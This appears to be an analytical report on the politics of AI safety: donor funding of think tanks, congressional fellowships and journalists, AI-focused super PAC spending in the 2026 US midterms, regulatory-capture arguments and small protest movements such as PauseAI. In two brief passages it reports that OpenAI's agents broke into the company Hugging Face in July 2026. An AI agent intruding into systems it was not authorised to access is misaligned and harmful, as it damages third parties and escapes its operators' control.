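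The Examiner quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", presumably President Biden's order on AI, which came out days later. Matheny was in a position to know, so his statement is stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between the order and what AI safety advocates wanted. But he was a chief executive promoting his institution to his own staff, and "informed" could mean anything from drafting a clause to sending a memo that an official read.

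RAND, CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which also took Open Philanthropy grants, all say that donors don't control their findings. They may be right about individual reports. But a donor can influence a think tank without changing its conclusions, for example by paying for ten studies of catastrophic risk and none of automated benefit fraud. Researchers can then report every result honestly and still leave officials with a distorted sense of which problems matter most.

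Matsakis found several new AI policy groups in Washington in 2023, most of them with links to effective altruism. Funding sometimes came through another organisation. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for example, was funded by Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. But Eric Gastfriend, who had once co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard, said he was the only funder of Americans for Responsible Innovation.

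Similar donors support journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters at outlets including Bloomberg, TIME and NBC News, as the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, says neither Tarbell nor its donors have any say in what the fellows write.

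The Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles, found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, and concluded that many of the angles suited effective altruists. However, its examples include chatbots that might encourage self-harm, bigotry in AI models, deepfakes and data centres' energy use. These are mostly the present-day harms that AI ethics researchers accuse effective altruists of neglecting, so the list is poor evidence that donors choose the stories. Comparing the fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters in the same newsrooms would be more useful.

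Funding for AI safety may soon come less from one couple and more from AI companies' employees. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links a possible $40 billion a year in new giving to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. A $36 million grant from Coefficient funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If groups like Redwood came to rely on donors with shares in the companies they investigate, the charge that AI companies pay for AI safety would be much harder to dismiss. Leicht also warns that a flood of money into a few visible organisations would raise suspicion and provoke a backlash.

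### Horizon's answer

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. The call for applicants, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, says that the host fully supervises and directs each fellow's work.

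The claim that Horizon doesn't screen fellows for ideology is mostly convincing, though one document counts against it. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, before Horizon was independent, which said the programme was open to people who shared the funder's concern with global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Horizon's later page about the fellowship didn't mention shared concerns. Some fellows have since published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI, which an effective ideological screen would probably have prevented.

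Even an organisation that doesn't screen can attract like-minded applicants because of where it advertises. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism jobs board, places the programme under "global catastrophic risks". Readers of that board are more likely than most engineers to worry about extinction, and they would be overrepresented among the applicants even if every interviewer were neutral.

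The placements support the claim of bipartisanship. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, so the fellowship isn't simply placing them with their own side. But working with both parties doesn't show that an organisation has no policy goals. A single-issue lobby has good reason to help members of both, since either might control Congress next year.

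Horizon's figures on later careers vary. Its call for the 2026 group reported that all its alumni had gone into policy, public service or graduate study. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives a newer and narrower figure of over 90 per cent moving into full-time roles in policy and government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic evaluation for donors, reports that every fellow interviewed intended to stay in public service, but that it was too early to measure the effect on careers. Many of these people already wanted government jobs, so their later careers can't be attributed entirely to the fellowship.

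These careers may matter more than anything a fellow does in one year. If Horizon's percentages hold, most of its more than 80 fellows will work in policy, and some will help write rules on AI. A critic would call this a donor's long-term investment in a friendly bureaucracy, while Horizon would say that bringing people into policy is the purpose of the programme. To decide between these views, a researcher would have to track whether alumni favour the policies that Coefficient's other grantees want, and whether they already did before the fellowship.

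### Is this unusual?

Outside organisations have paid for congressional fellows for decades. The American Political Science Association (APSA) has run its programme since 1953, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. APSA's *2025 2026 Fellowship Placements* (2026) lists eight fellows with congressional committees alone, including two with the Senate committee on health and education. TechCongress has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Its founder, Travis Moore, modelled it on a health fellowship funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation.

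Older programmes also have sponsors with something to gain. AAAS and a society for gene and cell therapy jointly sponsored Adriana Bankston, a recent fellow according to the Government Affairs Institute's *Director’s Desk*. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* describes with open pride the fellows' work on the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law that makes it easier to license new reactors. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. That rule would have barred the society's fellows from working on the ADVANCE Act. Congress could reasonably adopt it, but it would have to apply to all congressional fellows.

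Three things about Horizon's position are less common. It began with a single funder, whereas dozens of scientific societies each sponsor a fellow or two through AAAS. That funder had definite views about the risks the fellows would advise on, and close personal ties to the companies involved. It also funded think tanks that brief the same congressional offices. Each feature has precedents, such as the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's support for both health fellows and health research, but finding them all in such a small and new area of policy is rarer.

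The comparison programmes aren't entirely separate from Horizon either. Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, both cited TechCongress and AAAS to Politico as precedents. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. These sums are small for AAAS, which was placing scientists long before Horizon existed, so they don't undermine the precedent, but they do show how quickly a new funder can become part of an established system.

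The fellowships differ more in their graduates' later careers. Moore says two-thirds of TechCongress graduates move into public service or non-profits, while Horizon's figure is over 90 per cent in policy and government. The two figures count different kinds of jobs, and TechCongress has had much longer to lose people to the private sector.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend a lot of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if their job is to change minds or buy votes. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff offered an explanation in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). A legislator cares about many issues but doesn't have enough time, staff or information to pursue them all. A lobbyist who gives her research, draft text and political intelligence makes it easier for her to work on an issue they both care about, so she does more on it.

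In their model, a legislator divides a limited budget of effort between issues according to how much she values progress on each. Free help with one issue lets her achieve more on it without giving up anything else. The help changes her behaviour by enlarging her budget, without changing her preferences.

Suppose a senator has one aide for technology, trade and telecoms, who can spend five hours a week on AI. A full-time fellow adds about 40 hours. If the aide then moves two of her five hours to trade, the office spends 43 hours a week on AI instead of five, even though no one has changed the senator's mind. In one week, the fellow might compare two draft bills, sit through a company's briefing and tell the senator what it left out, write questions for a hearing, and agree the wording of a letter with another office.

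This fits much of what Politico and the Examiner reported. Blumenthal was already working on licensing, and Schumer's lieutenants were already responsible for AI legislation. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a fellow, wrote letters with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025, he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't tell the Examiner whether the fellow had helped. A fellow could have sped up this work without supplying the opinions behind it.

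Unlike Hall and Deardorff's lobbyist, who can take her help elsewhere if a legislator changes sides, a fellow works on whatever the host wants. The House Science Committee said its fellow was helping to promote innovation and American competitiveness, goals that a sceptic of AI regulation could endorse. A donor who pays for fellows therefore buys more attention to AI in general, from people the donor's grantee has selected and trained, but can't be sure which side will benefit.

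Congress needs the help because it has little technical expertise. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which runs its own AI fellowship for conservatives, says staff come to him because their boss wants "to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* traces part of the problem to the 1990s, when Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment. The office had produced about 750 reports and cost $22 million a year by the time it closed. Hammond's colleague Zach Graves thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million.

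AI companies subsidise legislators' work too, through lobbying, and they spend more. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year and Google $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Fifteen congressional fellows on $190,000 each would cost $2.85 million a year before overheads, about a ninth of Meta's figure. Spending is a crude measure, because a fellow works in the office all week while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. Still, legislators who refused every fellow would have to rely more on company briefings.

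In this theory, subsidies affect legislators' effort, so a fellow could have a large effect on which bills a senator writes and none on how she votes. That gives critics an answer to Dahl. A researcher could look for this effect by comparing offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that requested one but didn't get one, counting their AI bills, letters and hearing questions before, during and after the fellowship.

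An elite lobby also needs to win, though, and much of this extra effort has achieved little despite the group's money and access. Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. By September 2026, senior Pentagon officials were attacking effective altruism by name, and Forlini reports that President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown in AI development.

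### Elite influence or fake grassroots

Astroturf requires a hidden sponsor and a false show of spontaneous public support. On sponsorship, Horizon's disclosure was decent but incomplete. It named its fellows and their hosts on its website, which Politico used to trace many of them. The host offices knew that Horizon was paying, and could have found Open Philanthropy's early grant with a little searching.

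A voter reading about a senator's AI bill would have been less likely to make the connection. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the role of Open Philanthropy and the AI companies. He asked how people would react if the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC used a supposedly independent foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Levine wouldn't tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows beyond the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

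The more recent money is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* collects tax filings that list $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which wealthy people recommend gifts, so the filings name the manager and not the person. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, but outsiders can't check the original source of these gifts. Giving this way is common and legal, but Skaggs has a fair reason to want fuller disclosure.

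The astroturf charge fails on the second point. Fellows don't claim to represent voters. They advise an elected official who can ignore them, and most of their work is private. Think tanks present themselves as experts, and CNAS says it takes no institutional positions on policy. Alstott asked people to keep his licensing plan off the internet, which is the opposite of staging a popular movement. Tarbell's fellows write as journalists, and when one of them covered a dispute involving the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor, NBC News disclosed the connection.

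The nearest case to astroturfing is the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which the entrepreneur Daniel Colson launched in August 2023. Its first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance. Axios, Vox and other outlets reported its polls on AI, and it met two dozen lawmakers within about two months. Although an organisation with secret backers was telling politicians what the public thought, it was not astroturfing, because it did not pretend that its respondents had organised themselves, and anyone can examine a poll's questions and sample.

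The charge of "unaccountable elite influence" is more accurate, at least as a description of access. Moskovitz and Tuna can decide which experts Washington hears from, and voters can't remove them. The fellows are more accountable than their donors because an elected or appointed boss can dismiss them.

Concentrated funding also makes it hard for officials to tell how many independent opinions they are hearing. A senator might hear about a danger from the fellow in her office, then from a RAND witness, and then read about it in an article by a Tarbell fellow. The same donors could have helped pay all of them. The three may have reached their views separately, and they may be right, but she would need to know who funds them before deciding how much weight to give their agreement.

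## Company and donor money in the 2026 US elections

Election spending raises the same problem as policy fellowships on a larger scale, because voters see an advertisement and often can't tell who paid for it. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the US midterms by 6 November 2026, according to figures Gage took from Transformer's campaign-finance tracker. "Pro-safety" committees spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry side, led by a super PAC called Leading the Future, spent $27.9 million. Anthropic was the largest known donor on the safety side, so the charge that AI companies pay for AI safety is at least partly true of elections. It is less clear what Anthropic wanted or what the money achieved.

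### How donors stay anonymous

Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the safety network, is a 501(c)(4). It has three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy (for Democrats), and Defending Our Values (for Republicans).

Suppose someone gives $1 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which passes it to the super PAC Jobs and Democracy to buy advertisements for a candidate. The super PAC must name its donors in its reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so it names Public First Action. Public First Action doesn't have to publish its own donors' names, so a voter who looks up the advertisements can't trace the money any further. The main legal limit is that election work can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary purpose, which lawyers commonly take to mean that it must make up less than half of the group's spending.

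Anthropic chose to be named as a donor to the non-profit. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported that the company pledged $20 million in February 2026 on the condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer inferred from this condition that at least $5.5 million the non-profit had already sent to its super PACs came from other donors, who remain anonymous.

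The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for policy campaigns and polling, Public First Action can save its other donations for elections. Spending more on non-election work also raises the amount the group can spend on elections under the primary-purpose rule.

Anthropic announced another $20 million gift on 21 July, bringing its total to $40 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), which distinguishes these gifts from buying election ads. Public First Action says it has raised $80 million, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of that to Anthropic. The non-profit has not had to name the donors of the other half.

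Public First hid its role in one race. It gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos and that spent the same amount helping Manny Rutinel win a Democratic House primary in Colorado. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the payment the day after the vote, before Latino Victory Fund had to report it. The concealment was legal, but voters couldn't have known that an AI policy group was behind the advertisements. The arrangement meets the first condition for astroturf, a concealed sponsor. The second condition is harder to establish, because Latino Victory dates from 2014 and had endorsed Rutinel eight months before the advertisements ran. Public First's spokesman also said that Latino Victory Fund chose which advertisements to run.

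Leading the Future is more open about its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The super PAC also funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, but that group isn't its main way of influencing elections. Its reporting of payments is weaker. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that Leading the Future's two party committees had sent over 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware companies with mail centres for addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). If the complaint is right, voters can see who funded those committees but not which firms made their advertisements.

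### Why the totals differ

Transformer's staff chose which committees to track, according to *About This Tracker*. The $72.3 million covers only independent expenditures in federal races, meaning spending for or against a candidate, outside that candidate's control.

The industry's $27.9 million is probably too low. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had already put the network's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, and the network bought more advertisements after that. It spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) adds about $10 million for the general election, so the true figure may be nearer $37 million. Late reporting explains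 some of the gap. Gage found $3.2 million of spending to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, in FEC records, but $4.8 million in press reports.

Even at $37 million, the industry side spent less than the safety side's $44.4 million. Much of the safety side's lead came from one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th district. Pro-regulation groups spent about $19 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, while Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Outside that race, the tracked totals are roughly $25 million for the safety side and $20 million for the industry side.

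In October, Axios reported a total of $48 million from safety groups and individual donors, including researchers at AI companies (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). The total leaves out the industry side and stops three weeks before polling day. It measures something different from the tracker's $44.4 million, but the two overlap, so they can't be added together.

The networks' own figures are higher still. Public First claims more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Some of this may be overheads or transfers between committees. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million by 14 October, but $47 million of that went to other committees, and it had bought no election advertisements itself. Adding those transfers to the advertisements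 they later paid for would count the same money twice.

The safety side outspent the industry in the tracked federal totals, but state elections could reverse that. Meta planned to put $65 million into two committees for state races, more than the safety side's entire tracked federal spending. The $65 million is planned rather than recorded spending.

These figures all predate the reports that committees must file with the FEC by 3 December, which cover 15 October to 23 November. Those reports should show more of the late spending and name the super PACs' late donors, but they will not name the people who gave to Public First Action.

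### Who counts as AI safety

The safety total also depends on how analysts classify Guardrails Alliance, a group that opposes candidates supported by the AI industry. Curi calls it a "tech-worker-backed AI safety group" and reports that its super PAC and 501(c)(4) together raised $11.7 million. Gage calls it populist and lists money from AI company employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Brookings describes it as the work of rank-and-file employees at the dominant AI companies. All three descriptions could be accurate, since Gage classifies the group by its aims and the others put more weight on its supporters.

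Gage also classes Tomorrow Together as populist. Democratic strategists lead the committee, which announced $4 million in spending. Guardrails' largest reported spending in the general election comes to a little over $2 million. Excluding both groups lowers the safety side's total to about $38 million, which is still more than the industry's. Gage's classification affects the mix of donors more than the total, because it leaves out the unions and the employees who organised Guardrails.

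Sources also disagree about which groups are on the industry side. Gage calls Alliance for a Better Future, which backed three losing Republican Senate candidates, a "pro-AI group". The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls it a socially conservative AI policy group and quotes one of its advisers among the right's critics of AI.

### What happened to the candidates

The main general-election results, mostly from Gage's guide, are below.

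| Network or committee | Results |
|---|---|
| Public First, Democrats | Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won |
| Public First, Republicans | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost; Pete Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz won, after support in his primary |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost competitive races; candidates in safe seats mostly won |
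| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |

NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But a committee can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are almost certain to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this effect in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI networks also spent little on close contests. The Intercept found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, as reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

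The populist groups' record of 11 wins from 11 is also less impressive than it looks. Both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so his defeat is counted twice. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, and the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so some of those Republicans might have lost without the advertisements.

Party also explains most of the other results. The Democrats Public First backed won and most of its Republicans lost, as they might have done without its help. In Florida's 25th district, Singer, a Republican backed by Public First, lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported. Estimating the effect of the money would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who got no AI money, and even that would be difficult because the committees did not pick their races at random.

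The wave explains less about contests between members of the same party. Guardrails spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, who lost to fellow Democrat Angela Gonzalez-Torres. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee beat a progressive challenger in her primary with more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First committee. NDTV Profit describes her win as narrow, which would make it one of the races where money more likely mattered. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, write that she "sailed" to victory.

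The Bores race was the clearest fight between the two networks, and both have reason to be disappointed. Bores lost by only a few thousand votes, having polled in single digits before the attacks began, according to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin credits the backlash against the attacks, though $19 million of support must also have helped. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation". In Robert Dahl's terms, Leading the Future won the contest over the seat but may have lost the one over policy.

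Donors also cannot count on the support of candidates they help. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won Florida's governorship and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Its donors still have an advantage because they mostly need Congress to block bills. Supporters of regulation need both chambers to pass one, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and must then avoid a presidential veto.

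### The regulatory-capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when companies get the government to write or enforce rules in their interest and at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), raises this concern about AI safety rules, which the largest companies have the money and expertise to influence.

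The argument about Anthropic is mostly about costs. A law might require every developer to test its models, publish a safety plan and report accidents. Anthropic already does much of this, so the law would make its rivals pay for work that Anthropic would do anyway. Some of these costs are the same for any company, so they would be a greater burden on a start-up with 20 staff than on a company with thousands. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and may benefit from rules that match its reputation for caution.

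Anthropic's record on bills only partly fits the claim that it supports regulation to burden its competitors. In 2024, it asked for changes to California's SB 1047 that reduced the state's power to act before any harm occurred. It then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have had little reason to ask for a weaker bill, though it might have done so if it expected to bear the costs too.

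Anthropic endorsed a successor, SB 53, which became law in 2025. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and Public First later gave $3 million to a committee supporting his campaign for Congress. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks, and its strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups fall below that threshold, so the law does little to keep them out of the market. It could still cost OpenAI, Google or Meta more than it costs Anthropic, but those companies can easily afford it. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained that its fines could threaten smaller companies, which is also the opposite of what the capture argument predicts.

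The argument applies at least as well to the other side. Leading the Future wants a single national standard that overrides state laws. This would leave fewer rules for AI companies, in which Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested. In 2025, the industry's allies tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

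Critics of AI safety sometimes combine the capture argument with the claim that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate the debate while they argue for self-regulation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this claim in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and reply that executives share the debate with academics, politicians and campaigners who don't stand to profit. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the reply, though limited, is sound. A company that wants self-regulation also has no reason to pay for a campaign for binding laws, so critics who make both arguments need to say which companies each one applies to.

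The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans sent them customers. Anthropic could have both kinds of motive. Whether an AI law protects the public or established companies depends on its thresholds, exemptions and enforcement, not on its supporters' motives.

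### Employees against employers

Some AI company employees have given money to the side their bosses oppose. Curi names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher at OpenAI, among the safety donors. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, but its president funded Leading the Future and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found it. An employee who donates to the other side is unlikely to be carrying out a company plan, and may be acting to lower the value of any company shares he owns.

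That counters the claim that employers direct all of AI safety's political giving, but it doesn't show what Anthropic's motives are. Anthropic researchers Jan Leike and Peter Lofgren gave to Public First's committees, and their donations are consistent with both sincere belief and their employer's interests. Guardrails also raised only $11.7 million from all its donors, less than a third of what Anthropic alone gave to Public First Action.

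Other safety donors have no obvious stake in an AI company. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he gave because he feared that industry spending would frighten politicians into silence. McCarthy and Zald would call him a conscience constituent. Donors like him weaken the claim that AI safety is purely a company lobby, but wealthy donors who act on principle can still form an elite lobby.

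OpenAI's staff had more effect through protest than through donations. Brockman backed out of a planned second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, partly because of what Curi calls an internal revolt. NDTV Profit says the pushback came after Bores's defeat. Hashim and Irwin write that their own outlet's reporting reportedly helped cause it, so they had an interest in the story, but several other outlets also covered the withdrawal. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter ending in September.

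The revolt fits Haydn Belfield's theory that AI researchers have political influence because they are hard to replace. It is also good evidence that the people who build AI don't form a single lobby with their executives. But it took place at OpenAI, so it can't show why Anthropic supports regulation. It also doesn't prove that the staff feared extinction, since some may have objected to attacks on a Democrat or to the Brockmans' political giving, which went mainly to Republicans.

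Resignations are stronger evidence of sincerity because people who resign can give up more. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, which would make it hard to accuse him of promoting the company's products. But the Anthropic executives who decided to give $40 million to Public First Action may not have shared his motives.

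## Protests, letters, polls and supporter lists

A social movement in Charles Tilly's sense needs crowds that gather repeatedly. A few groups have been trying to build such crowds for AI safety since 2023. They have clear demands and some extremely committed members, but their biggest marches have drawn only hundreds of people.

### PauseAI's members and money

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 on Discord, a chat platform. The group wants an international treaty to pause development of the most advanced general-purpose AI. PauseAI has been a registered charity in the Netherlands since February 2024 and now has national groups in more than 15 countries.

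PauseAI's size depends on who counts as a member. Its undated list of achievements includes more than 2,000 members of its Discord server and more than 100 volunteers. Joining a chat server takes almost no effort, so the number of volunteers is the better guide to commitment. That number is probably too low now, because PauseAI's leaders reported in mid-2026 that about 200 people were applying to volunteer every month. The French chapter also has more than a hundred paying members, who can stop paying if they dislike what the leaders do.

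PauseAI ran all this on less than $600,000 over three years. In mid-2026, its leaders said they had money only until October and needed $300,000 a year to survive. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year, according to its leader, Joseph Miller, and the global organisation could promise to fund it only until the end of June 2026. PauseAI US is a separate body. In *AMA*, an earlier appeal for donations, Holly Elmore planned to spend $260,000 a year on salaries.

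Some volunteers receive small payments. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to give at least ten of them €175 a month during 2026. That is too little to live on, and PauseAI meant it for people who were already giving up their weekends, though a hostile reader might call them paid protesters. Public First Action, by comparison, says it has raised $80 million. Very little of the major funding in AI safety has gone to street protest.

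### Marches and walkouts

London has had the largest marches. In February 2026, more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, and hundreds marched again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The February march drew fewer people than the roughly 1,100 who work in AI safety worldwide.

In March 2026, Michaël Trazzi's group Stop the AI Race marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Futurism reported that Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. The group's event page lists 189 attendees. A reporter for Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, mostly men and nearly all white, which makes the group's count plausible. Trazzi may also be right that it was the biggest, which would mean that earlier American AI safety protests were even smaller.

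The marchers' only demand was that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing the development of its most advanced models if every other company did the same. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said he was open to this. The careful wording brought in at least one person when the group marched again in July. Robin Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

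Turnout then fell and recovered. About two dozen people came to a September rally outside Dreamforce, a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). In mid-November, about 150 gathered outside OpenAI, and the group held rallies in some 20 cities on the same day. An organiser counted about 100 people in Paris (La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*). By then, protesters were demanding that Presidents Trump and Xi negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities.

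The broadest coalition formed for a national walkout on 20 October. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and trade unions had launched a non-profit called Irreplaceable that August, and it organised rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters in San Francisco, with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race.

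These groups are independent and share an opponent, as Mario Diani's definition of a movement requires, but it isn't clear that they share an identity. In a note about another joint protest, Trazzi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who expected the participants to be "about half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups". He was joking, but people who see one another that way are closer to what Diani calls a coalition than to a movement.

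The core group's commitment is easier to establish. In 2025, Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office, and Guido Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's. The protesters meet most of Tilly's test for a social movement because they march repeatedly, share a demand and make sacrifices like these. They are weakest on numbers. A crowd of 300 can fill a street in King's Cross, but it is too small to show ministers that many voters support the cause.

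### Why the crowds are small

Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, concluded in 2025 that most AI advocacy had been "insider-focused: expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". Transformer, which quotes the finding, credits insiders with some successes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. But a new government can easily undo such work when few voters know about it, and the EU has already delayed parts of its Act.

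Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the lab's report, told Transformer that climate campaigners had succeeded with very different tactics because they agreed on one goal, limiting global heating. Screenwriters, people who live near data centres and researchers who fear extinction share no comparable goal. Rogers also thought that some technical specialists underestimated the public and could be "very rude and dismissive" about involving it.

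In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence, the lab's researchers argued that no movement yet existed. They listed five things one would need: a widely shared grievance, an event that makes the danger feel real, leaders with a compelling story, money and networks, and a political system open to change. At the time, they thought most people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it.

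The triggering event arguably came in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon's resignation message in September drew over 100 million views on X in a day, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Yet the Dreamforce rally the following week attracted about two dozen people. The lab's researchers think such events mostly amplify movements that already exist, and AI safety had only a small one to amplify. That explains the low turnout better than the rally's Thursday morning timing.

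### "Pacing the Frontier"

AI company employees had less trouble collecting signatures than protesters had drawing large crowds. In July 2026, the employees launched an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,100 signatures, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The letter could be a workers' protest, expert advice or company lobbying, and some facts support each description.

The case for calling it a protest is that its signatories have the bargaining power Haydn Belfield attributes to AI researchers, and signing together protects each of them from being singled out. But the Project Maven protesters asked Google to give up a contract. If a company endorses a protest aimed at it, either it has conceded very quickly or the protesters didn't ask for much.

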